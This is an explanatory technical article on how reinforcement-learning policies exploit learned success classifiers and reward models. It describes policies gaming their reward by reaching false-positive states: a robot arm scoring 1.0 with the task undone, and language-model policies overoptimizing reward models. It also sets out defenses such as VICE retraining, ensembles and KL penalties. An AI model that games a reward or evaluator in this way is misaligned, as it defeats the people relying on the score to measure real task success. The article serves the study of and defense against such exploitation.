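# Uncertainty-aware and regularized success classifiers as defenses against exploitation

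## Success classifiers as rewards, and how policies exploit them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in some state (for a robot, often the current camera image), a rule called the policy picks an action, and a number called the reward grades the result. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. On a physical robot, computing the reward is often the hard part. For example, no ordinary sensor measures whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box. Workarounds exist, but each new task needs its own equipment. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists several, including thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to sense the position of a door.

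A success classifier replaces the equipment with a learned model. It takes a state, image or video and returns a probability that the task is complete. A person supplies success examples (states or images of the finished task) and usually some failures. The model learns to tell the two apart, and the agent then practises with the model's output as its reward.

This arrangement is vulnerable because the policy can reach many states outside the classifier's training data. If the classifier scores some of these states as successes when the task is not done (false positives), reinforcement learning will tend to find them. A policy that learns to reach them for the reward is exploiting the classifier. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the classifier or its reward. They have compared several classifiers, used a cautious estimate of success as the reward, corrected overconfident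 probabilities, or smoothed the function that the network learns.

### From success examples to a reward

Write s for a state and y for its label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The network computes a raw output h(s), the logit, and squashes it into a probability p(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−h(s))). Training minimizes the average cross-entropy over the labelled states:

−[ y log p(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(s)) ]

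The loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A failure that the classifier scores at 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one scored at 0.99 adds 4.6. But the loss is summed only over labelled states, so it does not directly constrain p elsewhere. The policy maximizes the expected value of r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …, where r is the reward and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

There are four common ways to turn the classifier's output into r. The ranges below follow Wang (2021), *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, and the logit versions follow *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). Softplus(h) is log(1 + e^h).

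| Reward | As a function of the logit | Range | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/(1 + e^(−h)) | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.999999 |
| log p | −softplus(−h) | −∞ to 0 | −4.6 | −0.69 | −0.01 | −0.000001 |
| log p − log(1 − p) | h | −∞ to +∞ | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| −log(1 − p) | softplus(h) | 0 to +∞ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 13.8 |

Only p is bounded on both sides. Log p is bounded above by zero but has no lower bound, −log(1 − p) has only a lower bound, and the logit is unbounded. All four increase with h, so they rank any two single states the same way, but they differ in how much reward they add for extra confidence. Moving from a state scored 0.99 to one scored 0.999999 adds 0.01 under p and about 9.2 under the logit, so the forms without an upper bound reward overconfidence far more. Programmers often add an upper bound by hand. *Addressing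 reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the usual method, which replaces 1 − p with a small constant ε whenever it falls below ε, so that −log(1 − p) can never exceed log(1/ε). An upper bound limits the reward, but a false positive scored at 1.0 still receives the maximum.

The sign of the reward also matters, because rewards accumulate. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial imitation learning, a related method in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's behavior from the policy's and the policy is rewarded for resembling the expert. With −log(1 − p), the reward is positive at every step, so an agent can collect more by circling near the goal than by reaching it and ending the episode. Wang cites a calculation for an idealized classifier in which looping earns more reward than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is at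 least 0.618, and robot experiments typically set γ near 0.99. Log p has the opposite bias, because its reward is negative at every step and ending the episode stops the penalties. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that this leads to collapse in environments where the agent should stay alive.

Wang compared these forms on six simulated control tasks. The two positive forms, p and −log(1 − p), reached at least about 90% of the expert's return on all six. Log p worked on two, and the logit scored close to zero on three of the walking tasks. In most of these tasks a fall ends the episode, which favors a reward that encourages staying upright, so the ranking may not carry over to a robot that should place a book and stop. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a mapping from logit to reward by having a language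 model propose and recombine candidate functions. The best one outperformed the standard forms on environments not used in the search.

Papers differ in how they turn a success classifier's output p, the predicted probability of success, into a reward. Singh and colleagues use log p for a classifier trained on labelled examples, partly because log p often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which guides the policy before it first succeeds. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which trains one policy to do a task and another to undo it, uses −log(1 − p) for both.

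### A score of 1.0 with the task undone

Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, gives a concrete case of exploitation. A robot arm has to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward comes from a success classifier that stays fixed during training. In the recording the classifier's success probability reaches 1.0 while the object is not on the marker. The policy had learned to move the arm "in a peculiar way", and the training data contained no failures of that kind. The arm's odd pose was an unfamiliar state, and the classifier happened to score it as a success. (Why networks so often give high scores to states unlike their training data is a question in its own right.)

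A policy trained to maximize a classifier's score encounters false positives disproportionately often. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one unfamiliar state in a thousand, scoring half of those too high and half too low. The policy steers away from the states scored too low and towards those scored too high, so false positives soon make up far more than one in two thousand of the states it visits. Accuracy on held-out images from the original collection is a poor guide to this problem, because those images were collected before the policy began its search. Singh and colleagues conclude that only a set of failures covering the whole state space would prevent exploitation of a fixed classifier, and nobody can collect such a set for a robot with a camera.

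They also tested a fixed classifier on a real seven-jointed arm that saw only 84-by-84-pixel images. The three tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and inserting a book into a gap on a shelf, with 80 success examples for each and between 90 minutes and four hours of practice. The policies trained on the fixed classifier failed all ten trials on each task. A policy that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten trials of a single task about 11% of the time, but chance is a much less likely explanation for thirty failures across three tasks.

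Exploitation may not have caused every failure behind the 0% result. A classifier can also fail as a reward when its scores are near zero everywhere except at the goal, because the policy never finds anything to improve on. In the same paper's simulated door-opening task, the fixed classifier failed in nearly all of its five runs, and so did a true success signal that gave a reward only when the door was open. No policy can exploit a correct reward, so the failures under the true signal came from its sparsity. Some of the fixed classifier's failures may have the same cause.

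Fixed classifiers can also work well. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software suite for training real robots, used binary classifiers as the reward for routing a cable into a clip and for moving an object between bins. The resulting policies succeeded in all 100 evaluation trials on each task, after 31 minutes of training for the cable and 105 minutes for the two policies that moved the object back and forth. Each run began with 20 human demonstrations, which probably kept the policy close to states the classifier could classify reliably, though the experiments did not test this separately. The risk of exploitation therefore depends on how well the negative examples cover failures and how widely the policy explores.

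### VICE: retraining on the policy's own states

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents VICE, a method that addresses the coverage problem directly and that many later defenses extend. VICE starts from success examples alone, with no labelled failures, and alternates between two steps. It first runs the current policy, adds the visited states to the training set as negatives, and retrains the classifier to separate them from the success examples. It then updates the policy against the new classifier. If the policy has found a false positive, the next round of training labels that state a failure and lowers its score, which pushes the policy toward other states. The process resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces forgeries and another learns to detect them. Because nobody checks the visited states, VICE also labels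 the policy's real successes as negatives. Those states still appear among the success examples, so their scores settle at an intermediate value. If the policy's states were indistinguishable from the examples, a plain classifier would score them at one half.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once on success examples and states from a random policy. In simulation, a four-legged walker ended 0.64 from its goal with VICE and 2.71 with the fixed classifier, and a pushed object ended 0.09 from its goal with VICE and 0.25 with the fixed classifier. The gap was smaller on an easier maze, at 0.20 and 0.35. These distances are averages over five runs under one of the paper's two training objectives, and the other objective gives the same ordering. VICE also outperformed a true success signal on the walker and the pusher, which suggests that part of its advantage comes from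 giving the policy a smoother reward, apart from any protection against exploitation.

The original experiments needed a lot of data, with between 500 and 10,000 success examples per task and millions of interactions for the policy-learning algorithm. Singh and colleagues reduced the number of interactions by drawing negatives from stored past experience and using the network's raw output as the reward. On their three real-robot tasks, this version succeeded in 0% of trials for the mug, 100% for the cloth and 60% for the book. It reached 100% on all three once the robot could also ask a person to label between 25 and 75 images per run. The robot asked about the states with the highest predicted success, because only those could be false positives that the policy was exploiting. This worked better than the more usual rule of choosing the images on which the classifier was least certain.

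### Success detectors today

In these early systems, each classifier served one task. Current ones build on vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text together, and judge many tasks from a written instruction. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) catalogues 114 methods in five families. One family, outcome models, judges whether the task is done or will fail, as the early classifiers did. Others estimate progress, compare executions or predict future reward. The number of methods reflects research activity, not how many robots run them. According to the survey, the methods are used to reward a policy, filter its training data, choose between candidate actions, raise an alarm and decide when to call a human. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes learned visual rewards as increasingly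 common in the fine-tuning of robot policies.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) present two models that grade the video of a whole episode from 1 to 5. Because robot datasets consist mostly of successes, they created failures by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. They then used the larger model as the reward for a real robot arm on two tasks, in settings the model had not seen. Success rose from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer, over 20 trials each. With a person giving the rewards, the same procedure reached 75% and 90%.

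In a simulated experiment from the same paper, Lee and colleagues trained one model to predict success or failure and others to predict degrees of progress, then used each as a reward on three manipulation tasks. Improvement was clearly slower with the learned success signal than with learned progress. The simulator's own success-or-failure signal did about as well as the progress models, so a binary reward was adequate on these tasks as long as it was correct. Errors in the learned success signal are therefore a more likely cause of the slowdown than the use of a binary reward.

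In *Robometer* (2026), Liang and colleagues combine the two kinds of judgment in a single network that outputs progress at each frame, a success probability, and a preference between two executions. Its published training recipe ends an episode once the success probability passes 0.6, so a false positive both rewards the policy and stops the attempt. Both models have known false positives, even after training on far more data than the 80 images used in 2019.

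Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators and found the strongest good enough to rank finished executions, but none yet reliable enough to serve as a step-by-step reward. They explain that an evaluator needs to be more accurate as optimization pressure on it increases. When an evaluator filters a batch of videos, only its errors on those videos matter, whereas policy training keeps searching for more errors.

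A classifier that returned 0.5 for every state would have no false positives to exploit, but the policy would learn nothing from it. Less extreme caution can also slow learning, by lowering the score of a real success that looks new or by reducing the differences in score that guide a policy towards its first success. Learning speed is measured by the amount of interaction a policy needs to reach a given rate of true success. Evaluating a defense therefore means checking both whether it lowers the scores of false positives in unfamiliar states and whether it slows learning.

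## Why classifiers give high scores to states they have never seen

Exploitation has two causes. First, where a classifier has no training data, its score depends on how the network extrapolates, and common networks often extrapolate to extreme values. Second, policy training searches for high scores, so errors too rare to matter on average can determine which states the policy reaches. A better network can make the errors smaller, but the search still favors the largest ones that remain.

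### How the logit grows outside the data

Even a classifier with one input shows this effect. Let x measure how far a robot has pushed a block, with labelled failures at 0 and labelled successes at 1, and suppose training produces the logit h(x) = 6x − 3. The success probability p is then 0.05 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0.95 at x = 1, which fits the labels reasonably well. At x = 3 the logit is 15 and p exceeds 0.999999, which is higher than at the labelled successes, although no training example lies beyond x = 1 and a block pushed to x = 3 may have fallen on the floor.

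Pushing the block from 1 to 3 raises the reward by only 0.05 if the policy is rewarded with p, but by 12 if it is rewarded with the logit. The logit rises steadily over that range, so the policy can keep increasing its reward by pushing the block past the goal. Further training can make this worse, because doubling both coefficients, to 12x − 6, cuts the loss at each labelled point from 0.049 to 0.0025 but also raises the logit at x = 3 from 15 to 30.

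Many neural networks behave similarly far from their data because they are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units have positive inputs, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. It therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one such function in each.

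*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up an input almost always drives a ReLU network's confidence toward 1. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α traces a ray outward from the origin. The network's linear regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it, and since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in one. In that region the logit equals α(v·x) + a, where v is the region's slope and a is a constant. Unless v·x is exactly zero, the logit goes to positive or negative infinity as α grows, and the network's confidence tends to 1. The proof requires only that the slope in these outer regions is not zero, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this.

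The high confidence described by the theorem can be in either success or failure. Along the ray, p tends to 1 if v·x is positive and to 0 if it is negative, as happens in the block example for negative x. The theorem does not specify how many directions lead to false positives, but a policy needs only one that it can reach to exploit the classifier. Dividing the logit by a constant, a standard correction for calibration error, slows the logit's growth along the ray but does not stop it.

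*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes linear once the input leaves the training range, so the effect does not require enormous distances. The theorem does not cover smooth units such as GELU, which replace ReLU in many newer networks. In a measurement reported in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the output of a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

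Hein and colleagues also multiplied images of random noise by a factor α, increasing it until a trained image classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the valid range. When they clipped the images back to that range, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence on every dataset.

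### Unfamiliar camera images

Clipping matters because the theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, while pixel values are bounded. The relevant unfamiliar states for a robot with a camera are images of ordinary brightness with unusual content, and the evidence on these is less alarming.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets, with inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as noisier photographs or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions usually drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess available without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs matching the learned weights poorly, so that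 their signals shrink from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

Kang and colleagues did not study success classifiers, but if the tendency carries over, scores on strange images would drift to 0.5 for a classifier trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, and to 0.1 for one trained on nine failures per success. Neither score would be a confident false positive. This is compatible with the result from Hein and colleagues, who made inputs larger without limit, while Kang and colleagues kept inputs within the normal range and changed their content. Kang and colleagues restrict their claim to inputs with many dimensions, so it does not cover a classifier that reads only a few joint angles or coordinates, which is closer to the block example.

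The drift toward the constant had exceptions. A network trained to estimate age from faces predicted higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A strange input can thus produce an extreme prediction if it contains a cue the network relies on. Images altered on purpose to mislead the network were another exception. They produced larger internal signals than ordinary images did, and predictions further from the constant.

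Hein and colleagues showed that a deliberate search can make a classifier much more confident on noise images. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.463 in its top class on plain noise. They then used an algorithm to adjust each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise that confidence. The average reached 1.000, though the images still looked nothing like digits. The same happened on the other three datasets.

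They also tried training the networks to assign equal confidence to every class on noise. For one photograph classifier, this cut the average confidence on fresh noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes, but the search raised it back to 0.985. Confidence under search stayed low, at 0.112, only when the training included images found by searching. VICE similarly retrains the success classifier on the states its policy visits.

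A policy is a less powerful search method than this algorithm because it cannot set individual pixels and can produce only images of states the robot can physically reach. The experiment therefore gives an upper limit on the danger, but it shows that a classifier can have low average confidence on unfamiliar inputs and still have false positives close to them.

### A policy that seeks high scores also seeks errors

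Choosing the state with the highest score favors overestimates, even when the classifier is right on average. Suppose that each state's logit equals the correct value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Among states equally far from success, the one with the highest score is the one with the largest error. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives an expected largest error of about 1.5 among ten states, 2.5 among a hundred, 3.9 among ten thousand and 4.9 among a million. If the correct logit is −3 for every state, the correct score is about 0.05, but the best of ten thousand states will score about 0.70.

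*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this the optimizer's curse. It arises because the expected maximum of several random quantities is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. The overview gives the example of a learner that can either stop with a reward of 0 or move to a state offering many actions, each worth −0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but the learner may move on because some of the many noisy rewards will look good.

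The figure of 3.9 is probably too high for a real robot. A network gives similar scores to similar images, so ten thousand camera frames contain far fewer than ten thousand independent errors. But the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of independent errors, and even a hundred give 2.5.

A more serious objection is that some states are better than others, and a high score is also evidence that a state is good. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for ever higher scores also yields ever higher true value if errors are independent of true value and extreme errors are sufficiently rare. The proof assumes that true value has no upper limit, but no state can be better than one in which the task is complete. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports similar results from simulations with bounded quality, which repeatedly drew up to 512 candidates and kept the one with the highest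 score. Choosing from more candidates never lowered the true quality of the winner when errors were normally distributed, but it eventually did when errors came from distributions in which extreme values are much more common.

So independent errors of uniform size make the score too optimistic without necessarily misleading the policy. The danger comes from errors that are much larger for some states than for others, which extrapolation produces. Suppose that 9,900 of ten thousand states are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 1, and 100 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 5. The largest error is about 3.9 among the familiar states and about 12.5 among the unfamiliar ones. If the correct logit is −3 for all of these states, the top-scoring state is almost certainly an unfamiliar one, with a score above 0.9999, and it outranks a true success scored at 0.95.

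Before a policy first succeeds, every state it can compare is a failure, so no real success competes with the false positives.

### Why test accuracy misses the problem

In that example, the hundred unfamiliar states raise the typical (root-mean-square) error over all ten thousand only from 1.00 to 1.11. Even on a test set drawn from the same states, they would barely change the measured error.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a model that is accurate for almost every action leads an optimizer to choose a worthless one. An action t ranges from 0 to 1. Its true payoff rises linearly to a maximum at, for example, t = 0.99, then falls steeply to zero at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all actions, fits a straight line through the origin. The typical error is under 6% of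 the maximum payoff, because the line is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range. But the line is highest at t = 1, so the optimizer chooses that action, where the predicted payoff is 99.5% of the maximum and the true payoff is zero.

More data would not help here, because the model cannot represent the drop. A neural network could learn it, but only if its training data included enough examples from that last hundredth. Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting designed so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method, which evaluates an assignment with a fitted model, still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%.

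Thin coverage has a similar effect. An option that appears only a few times in the data can look best by chance, even when a better option has abundant data (*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, 2025). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves a version of this for rewards learned from comparisons, using a four-action problem in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset. The basic argument for pessimistic rewards is that a policy that instead maximizes a low plausible estimate of the reward has a loss that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

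Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) conclude in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behavior, that one rare region of wrong scores is enough to make a score unusable as a reward. Yet every accuracy figure they collected comes from behavior that nobody had optimized against the score. They recommend having people label the policy's attempts from both the start and the end of training, and reporting how much the classifier's error has grown. They write that how far a robot policy can optimize a learned score before the score stops tracking the task remains largely unstudied.

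Not every error does harm, however. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze policy gradient, a family of training methods that raise the probability of actions with above-average reward. In the simplest version of their model, the preference for an output y changes at the rate

π(y) [ r(y) − V ]

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. An error therefore has little effect if the policy almost never produces the output, or if the mistaken reward is still below average. The errors that harm are high rewards for bad outputs that the policy already produces fairly often. Even a middling reward can do damage if the bad output starts out more likely than the best one, because the policy may get stuck on it. Some errors help: too low a reward for a mediocre output can keep the policy from settling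 there.

This limits the selection argument, since a false positive is harmless if the policy never comes near it. But the protection weakens as training continues, because Shang and colleagues' guarantee requires the starting probability of the misjudged outputs to be exponentially smaller the longer training runs. Their theory also treats each output as a single choice, while a robot moves through many neighboring states. In the block example, the score rises all the way from the goal to the false positive, so a policy could probably reach the false positive in small steps even if it almost never visited it at first.

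Shang and colleagues ran experiments on four language models, each trained with 13 different reward models. Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, meaning how often they rank a better output above a worse one. Accuracy generally predicted the language model's improvement better when they excluded errors that their theory classes as harmless. Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may also mislead when the test outputs differ substantially from the policy's own.

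### Three kinds of false positive

A defense can work against one kind of false positive and fail against another, so it helps to sort false positives by where they lie relative to the training data.

Some of these states lie far from all the training data, like the block at x = 3. The classifier gives them high scores by extrapolating. In principle, these scores are the easiest to catch, because the states are so far from every training example. Distance-aware networks and limits on the classifier's slope are aimed mainly at scores of this kind.

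Other unseen states lie between known successes and known failures. The labels at x = 0 and x = 1 do not determine where success begins. The logit 6x − 3 gives the point x = 0.7 a score of 0.77, while 20x − 16, which also classifies both labelled points correctly, gives it 0.12. If the task is done only beyond 0.8, the first classifier wrongly scores every point between 0.5 and 0.8 as a success and the second does not, but the data give no reason to prefer the second. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) describes a related failure in a U-shaped maze. A classifier that received only coordinates gave raised scores to places near the start, whose coordinates were close to the goal's although the path between them was long, and the policy headed for a corner. Classifiers can also score intermediate states too low. According to *MURAL* (2021), a standard classifier tends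 to give unseen intermediate states scores near zero, which creates no false positives but leaves the policy without guidance.

The remaining kind lies close to known successes but doesn't match the instruction, as when a robot opens the drawer above the one it was told to open. Such an image may look too much like a success for distance or smoothness to distinguish it. In a test by Luo and colleagues, the reward model Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.

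## Ensembles and penalties for disagreement

The logits 6x − 3 and 20x − 16 both fit the labels in the block example, yet they give a block at x = 0.7 scores of 0.77 and 0.12. The gap shows that the data do not determine this score, which neither classifier would show alone. To use such gaps, an engineer trains an ensemble of classifiers on the same task, scores every state with all of them, and lowers the reward where their scores differ. The disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

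### Training the members

The members of an ensemble usually share an architecture and differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the training examples. Each member can also train on its own random sample of the data, which makes the members differ more but leaves each with fewer distinct examples. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained every member on all the data because training on less data gave worse models.

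Training moves every member's scores towards the same labels, so the members agree at the labelled states and, because their outputs change gradually, at nearby states. Elsewhere, the scores depend on the initial weights and the order of the updates, which differ between members.

However, different logits can produce nearly identical probabilities. At x = 3, the two block classifiers have logits of 15 and 44, which both correspond to probabilities above 0.999999. Comparing probabilities therefore shows almost no disagreement about this false positive. Comparing logits reveals the difference, but a modest penalty still does not remove the false positive. The mean logit is 29.5 and the standard deviation is 14.5, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves a score of 15, compared with only 3 for the labelled success at x = 1. Beyond the data, the mean and the standard deviation both grow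 in proportion to distance. The penalty outgrows the mean only if its weight exceeds the average slope divided by the spread of the slopes, which here is 13/7, or about 1.9. The required weight is larger when the slopes are more alike.

### Combining the scores

Let p₁(s), …, p_K(s) be the members' scores for a state s, with mean p̄(s) and standard deviation u(s). Three rewards are common:

- mean: r(s) = p̄(s)
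- penalized: r(s) = p̄(s) − λ u(s)
- minimum: r(s) = the lowest of p₁(s), …, p_K(s)

The weight λ sets the size of the disagreement penalty. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean is not a cautious rule, because an overestimate by one member still raises it. The minimum overestimates a state only if every member does, and it has no weight to tune. With five members, the minimum lies between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations below the mean, so it acts like a penalty whose λ varies within that range from state to state. Both the penalized and minimum rules produce a pessimistic reward.

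Suppose that five classifiers score three states. The first is a real success of a familiar kind, and the other two are false positives.

| State | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized (λ = 1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | 0.92, 0.90, 0.94, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.920 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar state | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.932 | 0.116 | 0.816 | 0.70 |
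| Shared error | 0.97, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.006 | 0.964 | 0.96 |

The mean ranks the unfamiliar state above the real success because four members give it very high scores and the fifth lowers the average only a little. The minimum reverses that order, as does the penalty for any λ above about 0.12. But all three rules rank the shared error highest. The penalty slightly widens the error's lead over the real success, from 0.050 to 0.058, because the members' scores vary less for the error. The median, another common rule, would do worst on the unfamiliar state because it ignores the one lower score and returns 0.99.

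The outcome also depends on the scale of the scores. If the reward is the logit, the familiar success has a mean of 2.46 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the unfamiliar state has a mean of 3.85 and a standard deviation of 1.50. With λ = 1, the penalized logits are 2.26 and 2.35, so the unfamiliar state still scores higher. Taking the ensemble minimum avoids this problem because the lowest probability is also the lowest logit. With a penalty, a λ that works in one paper may not work in another that defines the reward differently. For example, Coste and colleagues subtract the variance instead of the standard deviation. For the probabilities in the table, their penalty would need a λ above 0.9 to rank the familiar success first.

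### The limit on what more members can do

How much averaging helps depends on how far the members' errors are independent. Suppose that each member's logit has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of K errors is (1/K²)[Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²], which simplifies to

σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K )

Adding members shrinks only the second term. Five members cut the variance to 0.2 of its original value if ρ is 0, but only to 0.6 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, adding more members can't reduce the variance below half its original value.

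In the earlier example, the highest score among 100 unfamiliar failures exceeded 0.9999, ahead of a true success at 0.95. Averaging five classifiers with independent errors lowers the highest failure score to about 0.93, just below the true success. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest failure score falls only to 0.999, and averaging an unlimited number of classifiers would lower it only to 0.997.

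A disagreement penalty also misses the error that ensemble members share. The expected variance among their scores is (1 − ρ)σ², so if the correlation ρ is 0.9, disagreement reflects only a tenth of the error variance σ². Adding members makes the estimate of that tenth more accurate but provides no information about the rest. An ensemble's value therefore depends more on what makes its members differ than on how many it has.

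### A test on simulated robots

The closest direct test of a disagreement penalty against exploitation comes from Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*. Their agent learns from demonstrations that record states but not actions. In place of a success classifier, they train a network f to predict goal proximity, which is 1 at the end of a demonstration and 0.95ⁿ at n steps before the end. As in VICE, they keep retraining the network on the policy's own states, here with a target of 0. The reward for moving from one state to the next is

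f(next state) − f(current state) − λ U(next state)

where f is the average of five networks and U is their standard deviation.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks: navigating between rooms, crossing a maze, walking a four-legged robot to a flag, lifting a block with an arm (Fetch Pick), pushing a block (Fetch Push), and turning a block in a robot hand (Hand Rotate). To make unfamiliar states common, they used demonstrations that covered only some of the starting positions and goals, or that came from a less varied set of starts than the policy faced in training. Each result is the average of five runs.

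The best λ was small, at 0.001 for the two Fetch tasks and 0.01 for the others. This is partly because the reward is small. Gains in proximity add up to at most 1 over an episode, or an average of 0.02 per step if the episode lasts 50 steps. If the five networks differ by a standard deviation of 0.1, a λ of 1 subtracts 0.1 per step, five times the largest possible average gain, while a λ of 0.001 subtracts only 0.0001.

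On Fetch Pick, Lee and colleagues tried λ at 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and success was highest at 0.001. They say the other values did worse because larger ones kept the policy from exploring new states and smaller ones let it exploit uncertain predictions.

The penalty helped on Fetch Pick and Hand Rotate and made little difference on the other four tasks. Lee and colleagues also compared average success on four of the tasks with that of a rival adversarial imitation method. That method's binary classifier, the discriminator, is more like a success classifier than the proximity network is. The table gives the improvement over a single discriminator without a penalty.

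| Reward | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of discriminators | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Proximity itself | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Gain in proximity | 66.7% | 68.7% |

Most of the improvement came from predicting progress instead of a binary label. On average, the penalty added only 2.0% and 0.6% to the proximity rewards, although Lee and colleagues describe it as crucial and as working in synergy with proximity. Using several networks helped the discriminator as much without the penalty as with it. These figures are rough, and the paper also reports that the discriminator ensemble scored 39.7% below the full method, which does not match the table whether the percentages are points or ratios.

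Retraining on the policy's own states mattered far more. Without it, the proximity network overfitted the demonstrations and the policy did badly on every task, even with the disagreement penalty in place, so the penalty could not replace fresh negatives in this experiment. Pretraining on the demonstrations was less important, though leaving it out slowed learning on most tasks. A target that falls linearly with the number of steps did as well as the exponential one or slightly worse, and training the network only to rank states was ineffective.

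As in VICE, the retraining also treated the policy's successful attempts as negatives. In one successful Fetch Pick episode, the predicted proximity rose only from 0.015 to 0.072. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), a follow-up to the method, argues that assigning low proximity to everything outside the demonstrations also discourages exploring shorter routes to the goal.

Lee and colleagues also applied spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, to the rival discriminator. On Fetch Pick it raised success from 1.43% to 14.56%, still far below the full proximity method's 75.45%. It helped on most other tasks too, but usually didn't close the gap. Hand Rotate was an exception because only success ends an episode early in that task, so the discriminator's mostly negative reward pushed the policy to complete it.

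These experiments measure the policy's success but not how often the networks disagreed on false positives. The results support using a small penalty on some tasks, but they do not show that the penalty worked by catching the errors it was designed to catch.

### Larger experiments with language models

Researchers have tested ensembles more thoroughly on language models. The language model is the policy, and a reward model scores its written responses. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Exploitation takes the same form here, as the learned score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls.

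Coste and colleagues treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth and used it to label the preference data for training smaller reward models, which had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They also made a version of the data with a quarter of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained language model but differed in the random initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data.

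They applied two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses, up to 12,500 here, and keeps the one with the highest score. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance prevented any fall in true quality. Using the mean also prevented it when the labels were clean, but eventually failed when labels were flipped. Final quality was up to about 30% better than with a single reward model on clean labels, and up to about 75% better on flipped labels.

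Exploitation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance reduced exploitation but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. A KL penalty weight of 0.01 was then enough, with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. This result favors combining an ensemble with a restriction on how far the policy can move.

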